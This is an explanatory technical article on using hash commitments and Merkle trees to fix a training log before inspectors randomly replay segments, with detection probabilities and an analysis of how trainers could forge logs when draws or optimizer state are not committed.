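# Committing to Training Checkpoints Before Inspectors Choose Which Segments to Replay

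## What does it mean to commit to a training run before it is inspected?

A commitment to a training run is a short string of bytes that fixes the record of how one party, the Trainer, trained a neural network, without revealing that record. The Trainer publishes the string. An Inspector then picks a few stretches of the record at random, asks for the data behind them and recomputes them. If the results match the record, the Inspector gains some confidence in the stretches that nobody recomputed. That confidence depends on the Trainer fixing the record before the Inspector picks.

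Companies, scientists and states all have reasons to want a check like this. A company that pays a cloud provider to adapt an open model to its own data cannot see what the provider's machines did. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OVIG*, their protocol for outsourced training, that the provider could skip work to save money or plant a backdoor, and that ordinary benchmark scores may reveal neither. In science, Liu and Sharma (2026) complain in *Training Witnesses* that the burden of checking a paper's training run falls on readers and reviewers, who cannot afford to repeat it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that rival states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether the others are doing the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists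 re-running parts of a training run as a way to tie a deployed model to its declared training.

### Steps, checkpoints and the cost of doing it all again

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts them in steps. In one step the training program runs a batch (a small group of examples from the dataset) through the network, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, an early proposal to put the training record into a tree of hashes, writes a step as a function T that takes the current weights and a batch and returns new weights. A whole run is then T applied over and over:

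w₀ → w₁ → w₂ → … → w_N

The starting weights, the order of the batches and the settings (including random seeds) determine the final weights. On real hardware they do so only approximately, because graphics chips round and add numbers in slightly different orders. The Inspector has to allow for these differences when comparing results.

The weights alone are usually not enough to restart the chain in the middle. Many optimizers, the rules that turn a measured error into a change of weights, carry running averages from one step to the next. The program also keeps track of the state of its random-number generator and its place in the data. A checkpoint is the weights and all of this other state, saved at one step. A segment is the set of steps between two consecutive checkpoints that the Trainer has committed to. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier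 on 21,248 pictures in batches of 128, going through the pictures 25 times. That makes 4,150 steps, which they cut into 83 segments of 50 steps each.

An Inspector who checks a run by repeating it from w₀ has to do as much arithmetic as the Trainer did, because every step needs the output of the step before it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, rules this out because it takes too much computation. By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took the equivalent of about 3,640 days on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and training PaLM, from 2022, took about 29,600. An inspectorate that repeated every run would need as much hardware as all the trainers it inspects.

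Checkpoints make a cheaper check possible because each one is a place to start. The Inspector can load the checkpoint at the beginning of any segment, run the 50 steps and see whether the result agrees with the checkpoint at the end. This is a replay, and the cost is proportional to the number of steps replayed. For their 300,000-weight classifier Nguyen and colleagues measured 7.0 seconds for a full retraining and 0.88 seconds for replaying ten of the 83 segments, about an eighth in each case. (Their complete procedure costs more than retraining, about 1.7 times as much for this model, because their Inspector also trains a reference model for a separate statistical test.)

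A cryptographic proof that each step was computed correctly is stronger evidence than replaying a sample, and the Inspector can check it without redoing the step. But generating these proofs is still far too slow for routine use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that one system takes 122 to 249 seconds per step to prove fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly a thousand times what the step takes without a proof. The practical question is therefore how to get the most out of replaying a sample.

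### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length output called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing the last decimal place of a single weight in a checkpoint gives an unrecognisably different digest. According to *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, it should be computationally infeasible to find two different files with the same digest (collision resistance), a file that matches a given digest (preimage resistance), or a second file with the same digest as a given first one (second-preimage resistance). NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits against collisions, which means that finding one would take about 2¹²⁸ operations, or 3 followed by 38 zeros.

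The simplest way to commit to a file is to hash it and publish the digest. When the Trainer later hands over the file, anyone can hash it again and check whether the two digests match.

Binding means that the Trainer cannot later produce a different file that matches the published digest. Because the Trainer writes both files, binding depends on collision resistance, the hardest of NIST's three properties to achieve. Without it, a dishonest Trainer could prepare a harmless file and an incriminating one in advance, adjust both until their digests match, and publish that digest. SHA-1 provides fewer than 80 bits of security against this attack, and NIST has disallowed it for digital signatures since the end of 2013.

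Hiding means that the digest reveals nothing about the file. A bare hash does not fully provide this. If the file contains one learning rate from a few thousand plausible values, the Inspector can hash every candidate and see which one matches. The remedy is to append a random string, say 32 bytes, to the file before hashing, and to hand over both later. A leaf that holds only settings needs this protection, while a checkpoint with billions of weights is already hard enough to guess.

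The Trainer commits only to a log, which is the ordered record of checkpoints, batches, code and settings that it declares. It can no longer revise the log after committing, so the replay has a fixed claim to test. The commitment does not make the log true, because a Trainer can hash an invented record as easily as an honest one.

### A Merkle tree with eight leaves

Hashing the whole log into one digest would be binding, but the Inspector would need every byte of the log to check one segment. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. A Merkle tree also produces a single short digest, but it lets the Trainer reveal one piece of the log at a time.

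Suppose the log has eight pieces, numbered 0 to 7. The Trainer hashes each piece to get the leaves, h0 to h7. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, the Merkle root.

```
                     root
                /            \
           h0123              h4567
          /     \            /     \
       h01       h23      h45       h67
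      /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
     h0   h1   h2   h3  h4   h5   h6   h7
```

Only the root becomes public. To prove later that piece 5 belongs to the log, the Trainer hands over piece 5 and three more hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. These are the siblings of the nodes on the way up, and together they form the Merkle path. The Inspector then

1. hashes piece 5, which gives h5;
2. hashes h4 and h5 together, which gives h45;
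3. hashes h45 and h67 together, which gives h4567;
4. hashes h0123 and h4567 together and compares the result with the published root.

If the Trainer substitutes another piece 5, h5 changes, and so does every hash above it. To still get the published root, the Trainer would need a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same digest, at some level of the tree. The path also fixes the piece's position. Piece 5 is reached from the root by going right, left, right, and the Inspector combines the hashes in that order, so the Trainer cannot present piece 5 as piece 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a 2026 paper on checking a model's answers, calls the general tool a vector commitment, and a Merkle tree is the standard way to build one. Handing over a piece with its path is called an opening.

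Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the path. A log of 1,024 pieces needs ten hashes, and a log of a million needs twenty, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

Leaves and inner nodes need different hashing rules, or someone could pass off a pair of inner hashes as a piece of data. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies public logs for website certificates, therefore puts a zero byte in front of every leaf and a one byte in front of every inner node before hashing. Opening piece 5 also reveals h4, the hash of piece 4, so if piece 4 is guessable, it needs to be hashed with its own random string to stay hidden.

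### The order of the moves

With these parts the whole check takes six moves.

1. The Trainer declares the run: starting weights, dataset, code, settings, number of steps and length of a segment. In the outsourced case the client writes this declaration. Su and colleagues make it complete enough to determine the batch, the random seed and the learning rate of every step, so the Inspector's later randomness decides only which segments to open and has no influence on the training.
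2. The Trainer trains and logs, saving a checkpoint at each segment boundary. The end of one segment and the start of the next should be the same saved state.
3. The Trainer builds a Merkle tree over the log and publishes the root. The checkpoints stay on the Trainer's own disks.
4. Someone draws the challenge, a random set of k segments.
5. For each drawn segment the Trainer opens the starting checkpoint, the list of batches and the ending checkpoint. The Inspector verifies each Merkle path against the root.
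6. The Inspector replays each drawn segment and compares its result with the committed end. One clear mismatch is enough to reject the log.

The main burden on the Trainer is storage, since it cannot know which checkpoints it will have to produce and must keep them all until the draw. Longer segments require fewer checkpoints but more work per replay. Su and colleagues lengthened the segment from one step to 2,000 when fine-tuning a language model, which cut the stored and transmitted evidence by a factor of 1,996.

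The commitment hides each part of the log only until the Trainer opens that part. The Inspector sees the selected checkpoints and the data used between them, and nothing else from the log. If even that reveals too much, Shavit proposes that the Trainer hand over hashes first and reveal the data behind them only inside a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

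The sequence of committing, receiving a random challenge and then answering it is a basic pattern of interactive proofs in cryptography, and is much older than these schemes. In distributed computing, Du and colleagues' commitment-based sampling had remote helpers commit to their results before the organiser chose which ones to recheck. Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues, applied the replay of logged segments to neural network training.

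### The chance that a false log passes

Call a segment fabricated if its committed end does not follow from its committed start by the declared training. The Trainer may have skipped the work, or used other data. Let f be the share of fabricated segments in the log. A single random draw lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − f. If the Inspector draws k segments independently, the chance that every one of them is honest, so that the false log passes, is

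p = (1 − f)^k

In practice the Inspector would not draw the same segment twice. If a of the m segments in the log are fabricated, the first draw is honest with probability 1 − a/m, the second, if the first was honest, with probability 1 − a/(m − 1), and so on. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the Inspector misses every fabricated segment, and it is slightly smaller than (1 − f)^k.

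Take a log in which 10% of the segments are fabricated. One draw misses them with probability 0.9 and ten draws with probability 0.35. After 28 draws the chance is still 5.2%, and after 29 it is 0.9²⁹, about 4.7%. So an Inspector who wants at least a 95% chance of catching such a log needs 29 draws. Solving the formula for k gives the number for other cases:

| Fabricated share f | Draws for p below 5% | Draws for p below 1% |
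| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not include the length of the run, so 29 draws work as well for a log of a million segments as for a log of a thousand. The Inspector replays 2.9% of the training for the shorter log but only about 0.003% for the longer one, which is the method's main attraction for large models. The method is weaker against small falsifications, as the bottom rows of the table show, because the number of draws needed grows roughly as 3/f. In Berghoff's example, the Trainer has falsified five segments out of 2,500, and an Inspector who checks 50 misses all five about 90% of the time.

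How small p has to be depends on what the Trainer stands to lose. Shavit's Trainer breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply, so a modest risk of exposure may be enough to deter it. Su and colleagues make the loss explicit by requiring the provider to put down a deposit, which it forfeits along with its fee if any drawn segment fails.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with forged runs. Their forger trained honestly, then stopped and logged the last genuine checkpoint repeatedly for the remaining steps. By the formula, 35% of runs should pass ten draws when a tenth of the run is fake, 3% when three tenths are, and 0.1% when half is. They measured 31–49%, 2–4% and none, depending on the network. The 49% came from the image classifier, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of those, the ten draws missed the fabricated part. In the other, a draw hit a segment that the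 forger had abandoned after 35 of its 50 steps, but the error fell within the tolerance that the Inspector had set for rounding noise.

The formula holds only under two conditions, which Su and colleagues write down as explicit assumptions of their protocol.

The Trainer must fix the whole log before the Inspector draws the segments to replay. If the Trainer can still edit the log after learning which segments were drawn, it can compute only those honestly and insert them. It then passes inspection with probability p = 1, however many segments k the Inspector draws.

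The Trainer must commit before the segments are drawn, and it must also be unable to predict the draw. A Trainer that knows the 29 segments in advance can compute them properly and invent the rest. For a log of 1,000 segments, it would do 2.9% of the work and be certain to pass. Nguyen and colleagues did not test either condition. They drew the segments at the start of each run, never published a commitment, and used a forger that ignored the draw. Their results therefore support the counting argument but do not show what a Trainer that sees the draw could do.

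## What happens if the trainer can foresee which segments will be replayed?

A Trainer that foresees every draw is certain to pass, as in the earlier case of 29 draws from 1,000 segments. It can even start each of those 29 segments from an invented checkpoint, because a replay tests only whether a segment's end follows from its start.

If the Trainer can foresee the draws, the formula from the random case is badly wrong. With 97.1% of the log fabricated, (1 − f)^k gives a chance of passing of about 10⁻⁴⁵, and an Inspector who trusted that number would take a pass as near-proof of honesty. More draws barely help. If the Inspector replays 100 segments and the Trainer knows all 100 in advance, the Trainer does 10% of the training instead of 2.9% and still passes with certainty. In general, k foreseen draws from a log of m segments force the Trainer to do only k/m of the work, and the Inspector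 learns nothing about the rest.

Fines do not help either. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, a scheme that pays blockchain participants for training networks, work out when cheating pays. Leaving out competition between trainers, their expression for the expected gain is

Q·R − (1 − Q)·γR − ρM

where R is the reward, M the cost of the full training, ρ the share that the Trainer does honestly, Q its chance of passing and γR the fine if it fails. An honest Trainer gains R − M. A Trainer that foresees the 29 draws has Q = 1 and ρ = 0.029, so it gains R − 0.029M. The fine drops out of the expression, however large it is.

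Under an agreement between states, the Trainer could gain chip time by running its chips for the full declared period and spending 97.1% of that period on a model it never declared. Baker and colleagues point out that chip accounting may limit the computing power available for a forgery to what the declared run would have used. A forgery that needs only 2.9% of the run's computing power is well within that limit.

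Short runs with few draws also lose their protection if the provider can foresee the draws. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, calculate that ten unforeseen draws from a run of 200 steps have a 5.0% chance of catching a bad step if the run contains one, 22.8% if it contains five and 40.9% if it contains ten. A provider that knew the ten draws while writing its log would reduce all three chances to zero.

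### Knowing some of the draws

Suppose the Trainer learns j of the k draws before it fixes its log, and cannot predict the other k − j. It computes the j segments honestly, so replaying them cannot catch it. Each of the remaining draws lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − f, as before. The chance that the false log passes is therefore

p = (1 − f)^(k − j)

A leaked draw simply stops counting. With a tenth of the log fabricated and 29 draws:

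| Draws the Trainer knows | Draws that still count | Chance that the log passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% |
| 9 | 20 | 12% |
| 19 | 10 | 35% |
| 24 | 5 | 59% |
| 29 | 0 | 100% |

The formula slightly overstates the Trainer's chance of escaping detection. In a log of 1,000 segments, all 100 fabricated ones must lie among the 981 that the Trainer does not expect to be replayed, so each remaining draw is a little more likely to hit one. With 19 known draws, the exact chance of escape is 34%.

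An Inspector who knew that 19 draws had leaked could add 19 fresh ones and return to 4.7%, using 48 replays instead of 29. But Inspectors rarely know how many draws have leaked.

Splitting the draw among several people limits the damage if one person's picks leak early. In *SEDULity* (2025), another blockchain design, the prover first uploads a proof package for every training stage, and then each member of a committee picks a few stages at random. If five members draw six stages each, a log with a tenth of its stages fabricated passes all 30 draws 4.2% of the time. If one member had chosen early and told the prover, only the other 24 draws could catch the fabrication, and the log would pass 8.0% of the time.

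### Choosing among several draws

A Trainer can also gain without foreseeing anything, if it gets more than one draw and can keep the one it likes. Say that it has fixed a false log, that a single draw misses the fabricated segments with probability p, and that the Trainer can pick among T independent draws. It fails only if every one of the T draws catches it, which happens with probability (1 − p)^T. So it passes with probability

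1 − (1 − p)^T ≤ T·p

The right-hand side is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Unlike the exact expression on the left, the bound doesn't require independent draws, so an Inspector can rely on T·p even when the draws overlap or depend on one another. The bound is close to the exact value while T·p is small, but it gives no information once T·p passes 1.

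For a log with a tenth fabricated:

| T | Chance of passing 29 draws | Draws needed to keep T·p below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 29 |
| 10 | 38% | 51 |
| 100 | 99% | 73 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 94 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 160 |

So ten tries are enough to make a check that looked sound unreliable, but the Inspector can fix this with fairly few extra replays if it can put an upper limit on T. Each tenfold increase in T requires about 22 more replays.

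Several quite different kinds of cheating come down to a larger T.

Retries are the most obvious way for a trainer to get more attempts. The trainer claims that the disk holding a drawn checkpoint failed, the Inspector agrees to draw again, and T becomes 2. Resubmitting after a rejection also adds an attempt. Nguyen and colleagues let a rejected scientist post another candidate run, but their ledger keeps every candidate with its verdict, so anyone can count the attempts. With their ten draws, a run that is one-tenth fabricated passes 35% of the time, and at least one of three such runs passes 72% of the time.

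Someone can also bias the randomness if they see a random value before others do and can suppress it, because they can then choose whether to keep that value or have a new one drawn.

A Trainer can also commit to several false logs and wait for the challenge before deciding which one to present, which gives it one chance per log. All the logs may face the same challenge, so the chances are not independent, but their total is still at most T·p. Spare logs are easiest to produce when the challenge is a hash of the commitment, because changing one byte of the log then gives a new challenge (grinding).

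The bound T·p holds only if the Trainer fixes each log before it sees the draw for that log. If it sees even one draw first, it can build that log to fit the draw and again pass with certainty.

### Ordinary ways to find out

The trainer can foresee which segments will be replayed without breaking any cryptography. The simplest way this happens is that the Inspector follows a fixed schedule, such as replaying the first segment, the last one and every hundredth in between. Such schedules are tempting because nobody can accuse the Inspector of singling anyone out. In 2020, Berghoff warned against any predefined set of checks.

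A less obvious way for the Trainer to foresee the segments is through the random seed. A computer normally makes its "random" picks by feeding a starting number, the seed, into a fixed procedure, so the same seed always gives the same picks. Publishing the seed in advance lets outsiders confirm that the Inspector did not cheat, but it also lets the Trainer work out which segments will be replayed. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a paper on hardware benchmarks, includes a test of the effect of knowing the seed in a related setting, where a check multiplies a claimed result by random numbers generated from a seed. When the producer of the result knew the seed, a result that was off by half its own size passed. The check rejected the same result once the random numbers came from a hash of the result.

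A seed that the Trainer can guess is nearly as bad. Suppose the Inspector's program takes its seed from the computer's clock, in whole seconds, and the Trainer has the program and knows in which minute the Inspector will run it. That leaves 60 possible seeds. The Trainer can compute the draw for each of them, and any given segment has a chance of 0.971⁶⁰, about 17%, of appearing in none. So roughly 170 of the 1,000 segments are safe to fabricate. By the formula, a log with that much fabrication survives 29 draws less than half a percent of the time, and this Trainer always survives. If it knows only the hour, there are 3,600 seeds, practically every segment turns up in at least one of the draws, and the certainty is gone. (The example also shows that knowing where the draws will not fall is as good as knowing where they will.)

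If an Inspector reused the training seed to choose segments, the Trainer could predict the choice, because it needs that seed to shuffle its data in the declared way. Zhao and colleagues have the verifier choose segments using her own secret, independent of the training seed, after the prover has posted its hashes.

An Inspector can also leak the plan by emailing the list of segments to a colleague, or by asking for particular pieces of the dataset a week early so that the replay can start on time. The Trainer can also learn the plan if the Inspector reveals draws epoch by epoch during training. Most of these schemes don't protect against an Inspector who works for the Trainer. Xia and colleagues exclude collusion between provider and auditor from their threat model, and Nguyen and colleagues leave dishonest verifiers to future work.

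The Trainer may also foresee that nobody will replay anything, which is full foresight with k = 0. Zhao and colleagues show that this is a danger when the Inspector is a paid stranger. If the check works, no sensible Trainer cheats, so an Inspector who has to pay for the replays does better by reporting "success" without running any. That makes cheating safe again. They prove that when Inspectors report only success or failure, and checking costs something, no payment rule gives a stable outcome in which both sides are always honest. Their remedy is to plant harmless deviations in the log as "flags" and pay the Inspector for each one it finds in the stages it was supposed to replay.

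### Proof-of-Learning and the largest updates

Even without a leak, the Trainer can foresee which segments will be replayed if it can work out the selection from its own log. The documented case is *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to let a model's owner prove that it had done the work of training, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen the weights. The owner logs the weights at regular intervals, the batches used in between, hashes of the training data and the settings. It encrypts the log so only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can timestamp it or publish it in a public ledger. The owner therefore fixes the log before anyone inspects it, which meets one of the two conditions for the counting argument.

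The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between the two checkpoints of every segment. Within each epoch (one full pass through the data), it sorts the segments by this distance and replays the Q segments that moved furthest. A segment passes if the recomputed weights are within a set tolerance of the logged ones. A run of E epochs needs Q × E replays.

Jia and colleagues thought a verifier with a limited budget should check the largest updates first. Honest updates tend to be small, because training with large ones overshoots. A forger who wants to reach somebody else's weights with little computation might train for a few epochs with very large steps, or leave a jump somewhere in the log, and either would produce an unusually large update. Jia and colleagues also expected a forger's errors to be easier to detect in large updates. They noted that a verifier who picks enough updates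 at random can be confident that the log is valid, but their algorithm does not pick at random.

Nothing in the rule is secret, so the Trainer can use the log to measure the same distances, sort them the same way and get the same list before it commits to anything. For any given log, the chance of passing is therefore either 0 or 1, and the Trainer can find out which in advance. It can also revise the log and check again as often as it likes, so T has no upper limit. Later work defeated the scheme. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Fang and colleagues, describes forgeries that pass under a range of verification settings and concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises.

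A year before Proof-of-Learning, Berghoff considered a softer version of the idea, in which the verifier draws segments at random but gives unusual-looking ones a higher chance. An attacker might make its bad segments look ordinary, which he estimated would return its chance of escaping to what it would be under plain random sampling. An attacker who does the same against a deterministic rule escapes every time. That difference seems to deserve more attention than which signal the verifier ranks by.

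Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that any fixed criterion for suspicion invites cheaters to design around it. They compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

### What people have proposed since

Zhao and colleagues address this by choosing segments uniformly at random, without replacement, using the verifier's secret. Because they aim only to make cheating unprofitable, not to catch every cheat, they can keep the number of replays small.

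Foreseeing which segments will be replayed gives the Trainer little advantage if the Inspector also tests every segment. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) run a test that takes little computation on every segment and keep replays for a few suspicious ones. The test uses the fact that a network briefly memorises what it has just seen. It compares the network's error on each example with its average error on data held back from training. The gap jumps at the first checkpoint after the network trains on the example, then slowly fades. If the Trainer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the declared data, the jump should be missing or too small. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are fairly small language models, a small sample of the data was enough to find the pattern, and the methods can add as little as 1.3% to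 the computation of the original run. But this is weaker evidence than a replay, since it shows only that the network has probably seen the data, and Choi and colleagues say their methods are not provably robust.

*PoLO* (2025) drops replay, so the Trainer has no segment selection to foresee. Instead, the owner embeds a chain of watermarks (hidden patterns in the weights) during training, and the verifier checks the chain. Unlike replay, this check doesn't involve the dataset, so it seems to offer little to an Inspector who wants to know what the Trainer trained on. The claim that PoLO avoids the attacks on Proof-of-Learning is based on analysis, not a new experiment.

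Liu and Sharma keep replay but do not list the draws in advance, so there is no plan to leak. Once a training step has been added to a signed chain of records, their software decides, with a fixed probability, whether to replay it. However, the software runs alongside the Trainer's own, and the fast version relies on an obfuscated program that they assume the Trainer can neither forge nor alter. If that assumption failed, the Trainer might well be able to foresee the draws.

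Xia and colleagues build on the idea behind Proof-of-Learning and add the randomness it lacked. The provider reports the loss and the size of the weight update at every step, and the auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these look. The auditor uses part of the budget on steps drawn at random from the top of the ranking and the rest on steps drawn at random from all those not yet selected. The two sides register the ranking rule, the budget and the source of randomness before training starts, and the draw happens only after the provider has sealed the log.

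The provider can still compute the ranking, so it knows which steps the auditor is likely to favour, though not which ones the auditor will draw. The rule for j known draws gives a rough idea of how much this partial foresight weakens the audit. Suppose the auditor splits 29 draws into 15 from the top of the ranking and 14 from the rest, and the provider keeps all of its fabricated steps, a tenth of the log, out of the top. Then only the 14 draws can catch a fabricated step, and the log passes about 23% of the time. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can smooth its reports on purpose, and that with a small budget the rounding can leave no draws for the rest of the log. In their own 7-billion-weight test runs, where nobody was trying to avoid detection, the top of the ranking contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

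## What can a trainer change after the segments are chosen, and what must the commitment contain to prevent it?

Suppose the Trainer has published its root on time and cannot foresee the draw. When the Inspector asks it to open 29 segments, the Trainer can still change anything the root does not cover. Besides the weights at both ends of a segment, a replay needs the optimizer state, random seed, batches, code and settings. If the Trainer supplies any of these only when asked, it can pick whichever value makes the replay succeed. How much it gains depends on the input, but choosing the optimizer state freely can be enough on its own to make an invented log pass.

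### Reaching any weights with a free momentum value

Many optimizers use momentum. For each weight w they keep a velocity v, a running total of past gradients in which older ones gradually fade. (The gradient g is the direction and rate at which the error grows as the weight increases.) In one step of the simplest version, the optimizer fades the old velocity by a factor μ, adds the new gradient and moves the weight against the result, scaled by the learning rate η:

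w' = w − η(μv + g)

The Inspector takes w and w' from the committed checkpoints, η and μ from the settings, and computes g from w and the batch. If the commitment covers only the weights, v comes from the Trainer, who can solve the equation for it:

v = ((w − w')/η − g)/μ

Suppose η = 0.1, μ = 0.9 and g = 0.2, and the Trainer has invented a log in which a weight goes from 1 to 0.5. The Trainer then needs v = (0.5/0.1 − 0.2)/0.9 = 4.8/0.9 ≈ 5.33. When the Inspector replays the step with this value, the update is 0.1 × (0.9 × 5.33 + 0.2) ≈ 0.5, which takes the weight from 1 to 0.5, as logged.

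A network has a separate velocity for every weight, so the Trainer can solve the equation for each one and reach any set of weights in a single step. Those weights could be random numbers or somebody else's model. This takes one gradient calculation per drawn segment, about as much work as an honest step, and no work for the segments the Inspector did not draw. Adam, the optimizer in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, also keeps a running average of gradients, and the same algebra works there.

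An Inspector might notice that 5.33 is an odd value, because with a steady gradient of 0.2 the velocity would settle at 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. But a limit on the velocity would only slow the Trainer down. With any v between −2 and 2, the Trainer can move the weight from 1 to anywhere between 0.8 and 1.16, and so can still choose the direction of every step.

Longer segments make the forgery harder. Over 50 steps the equation no longer gives an exact answer, because each gradient depends on where the earlier steps landed. The Trainer can guess a starting velocity, run the segment, see how far the result is from the target and correct the guess, but this may take several attempts and may not converge. But the starting velocity has more influence over a long segment. With μ = 0.9, each unit of it moves the weight by about 8.95η over 50 steps, compared with 0.9η in one.

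Committing to v works only if the Inspector also compares it with the replayed value. Otherwise the Trainer can do the same algebra for every segment before the draw and commit to the invented velocities along with the weights. With one-step segments this saves no work, because the Trainer still has to calculate a gradient for each step, but it lets the Trainer choose where the run ends up. Replaying the preceding segment exposes an invented velocity, because the replay ends with a different velocity from the committed one. The Inspector therefore has to compare the optimizer state as well as the weights at the end of each replay. The velocity at the end of one step then fixes the velocity at the start of the next, and the Trainer has no value left to choose freely.

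Liu and Sharma identify similar weak points in proving their own system sound. They find that a trainer can slip an invalid update into the record only by swapping the optimizer state, the compressed fingerprint of the weights, or both. Their software therefore hashes the optimizer state before and after every step and requires each "after" hash to match the next "before" hash. To keep this fast, they use a simple hash with secret random coefficients. Two different states have at most a one-in-two chance of matching in one round, so twenty independent rounds would bring the chance below one in a million. Su and colleagues also include the optimizer state in their checkpoints, but their analysis does not cover attacks on it.

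### Free batches, seeds, settings and code

Without momentum, a step moves the weights by −ηg, so a Trainer with an invented log needs a batch whose gradient step leads from one checkpoint to the next. If nothing fixes the data, it can make such a batch. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes forgeries of this kind, in which the forger first generates dummy weights for all the intermediate checkpoints. Then, for each neighbouring pair, it makes small changes to arbitrary data points until training on them turns the first set of weights into the second. The forger logs fewer steps than the original run took, so the forgery takes less computation than honest training.

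If the dataset is fixed but the batch list is not, the Trainer can choose only among real examples. The 21,248 training pictures for Nguyen and colleagues' image classifier still allow about 10³³⁸ different batches of 128. Each gives an average of 128 ordinary gradients, and it seems unlikely that any of them leads to arbitrary weights. The danger is greater when the Inspector accepts an approximate match, because the Trainer can then try batches until one falls within the tolerance. The Inspector would also learn only that the listed examples could have produced the segment, not whether the Trainer trained on them.

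A Trainer can search over seeds in a similar way. In Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, the program uses random numbers to decide how to flip and crop each picture. If the Trainer is free to choose the seed, it can run the segment with different seeds and keep the closest result, with each try requiring one replay. If the program also uses that seed to shuffle the data, the Trainer can change the batches by changing the seed.

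If the Trainer may declare the learning rate after the draw, it can repeat its last genuine checkpoint, as Nguyen and colleagues' forger did, and say that the rate was zero in those segments. Then w' = w, and every repeated checkpoint replays perfectly. This would not look strange near the end of a run, since many training schedules lower the learning rate almost to zero. Using the learning rate to steer towards chosen weights is much harder, because it can change the length of a step but not its direction. Jia and colleagues considered a forger who tunes the learning rate to reach stolen weights and found that its log fails their check.

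If the commitment does not cover the code, the Trainer can hand over a training program with one extra line that loads whatever weights it wants at step 31,250. Committing to the code beforehand stops the Trainer from adding that line after the draw, but the Trainer could have added it before committing, so somebody has to read the program. Liu and Sharma also limit the length of the program that performs a training step, so that information can enter the model only through the data. A network of 300,000 weights takes up 1.2 megabytes, which is too large to fit in a program of a few dozen kilobytes.

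### What goes into a leaf

The Trainer loses these options if everything that a replay uses is under the root before the draw. For a log with one leaf per checkpoint, the leaf for checkpoint i could look like this, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining byte strings end to end:

```
leaf i = H( 0x00 ‖ run identifier ‖ i ‖ step number
            ‖ H(weights) ‖ H(optimizer state)
            ‖ H(random-generator and data-loader state)
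            ‖ H(batch list up to checkpoint i+1)
            ‖ H(code and settings) ‖ salt )
```

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Run identifier | The Trainer reuses segments from an older run, or one log for two declared runs |
| Position and step number | The Trainer opens segment 700 when the Inspector drew segment 200, or changes the number of steps between checkpoints |
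| Weights | The Trainer replaces a checkpoint with one that fits the replay |
| Optimizer state | The Trainer solves for a velocity that leads to the committed end |
| Random-generator and data-loader state | The Trainer searches for a convenient seed, or resumes at a different place in the data |
| Batch list | The Trainer picks the examples after the draw |
| Code and settings | The Trainer declares a learning rate of zero, or adds a special case to the program |
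| Salt (a random string) | Outsiders guess the contents of leaves that the Trainer has not opened |

The run identifier works best if the Trainer does not choose it. Liu and Sharma begin each record with a nonce (a number used for only one run), the configuration, a hash of the starting state and a hash of the code. Their verifier allows one attempt per nonce and counts an abandoned run as a failure, so a Trainer can't keep restarting until it gets a draw it likes.

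Each field has its own hash so that the Trainer can open some fields and withhold others. To replay the segment from checkpoint 200 to checkpoint 201, the Inspector needs the weights and optimizer state of both. It does not need the batch list in leaf 201, which belongs to the next segment, so the Trainer hands over only the hash of that list. But anyone who knows the shuffling seed could guess the list and confirm it against the hash. The salt at the end of the leaf does not prevent this, because the Trainer reveals it when opening the leaf. Any field that should stay hidden after that needs its own salt.

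All this adds very little to what the Trainer must send. A log of 1,000 segments has 1,001 checkpoints, so a path is ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The record inside the leaf takes up about 240 bytes. Opening both ends of 29 segments requires sending at most 33 kilobytes of records and paths.

### Fixing the dataset

A batch list identifies examples by number, such as "example 10,417", so the commitment must also fix which example has each number. A second Merkle tree can do this, with example i in leaf i. For Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, a 50-step segment uses 6,400 pictures, and each picture's Merkle path has 15 hashes, so the Trainer would send at most 3 megabytes of paths along with the pictures.

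The Trainer must publish this dataset root before the root of the log. If it published both together at the end, it could invent all the checkpoints, craft data that lead from each one to the next, put those data in the dataset, and commit to everything. Every segment would then replay correctly, so the Inspector's unpredictable draw would give no protection.

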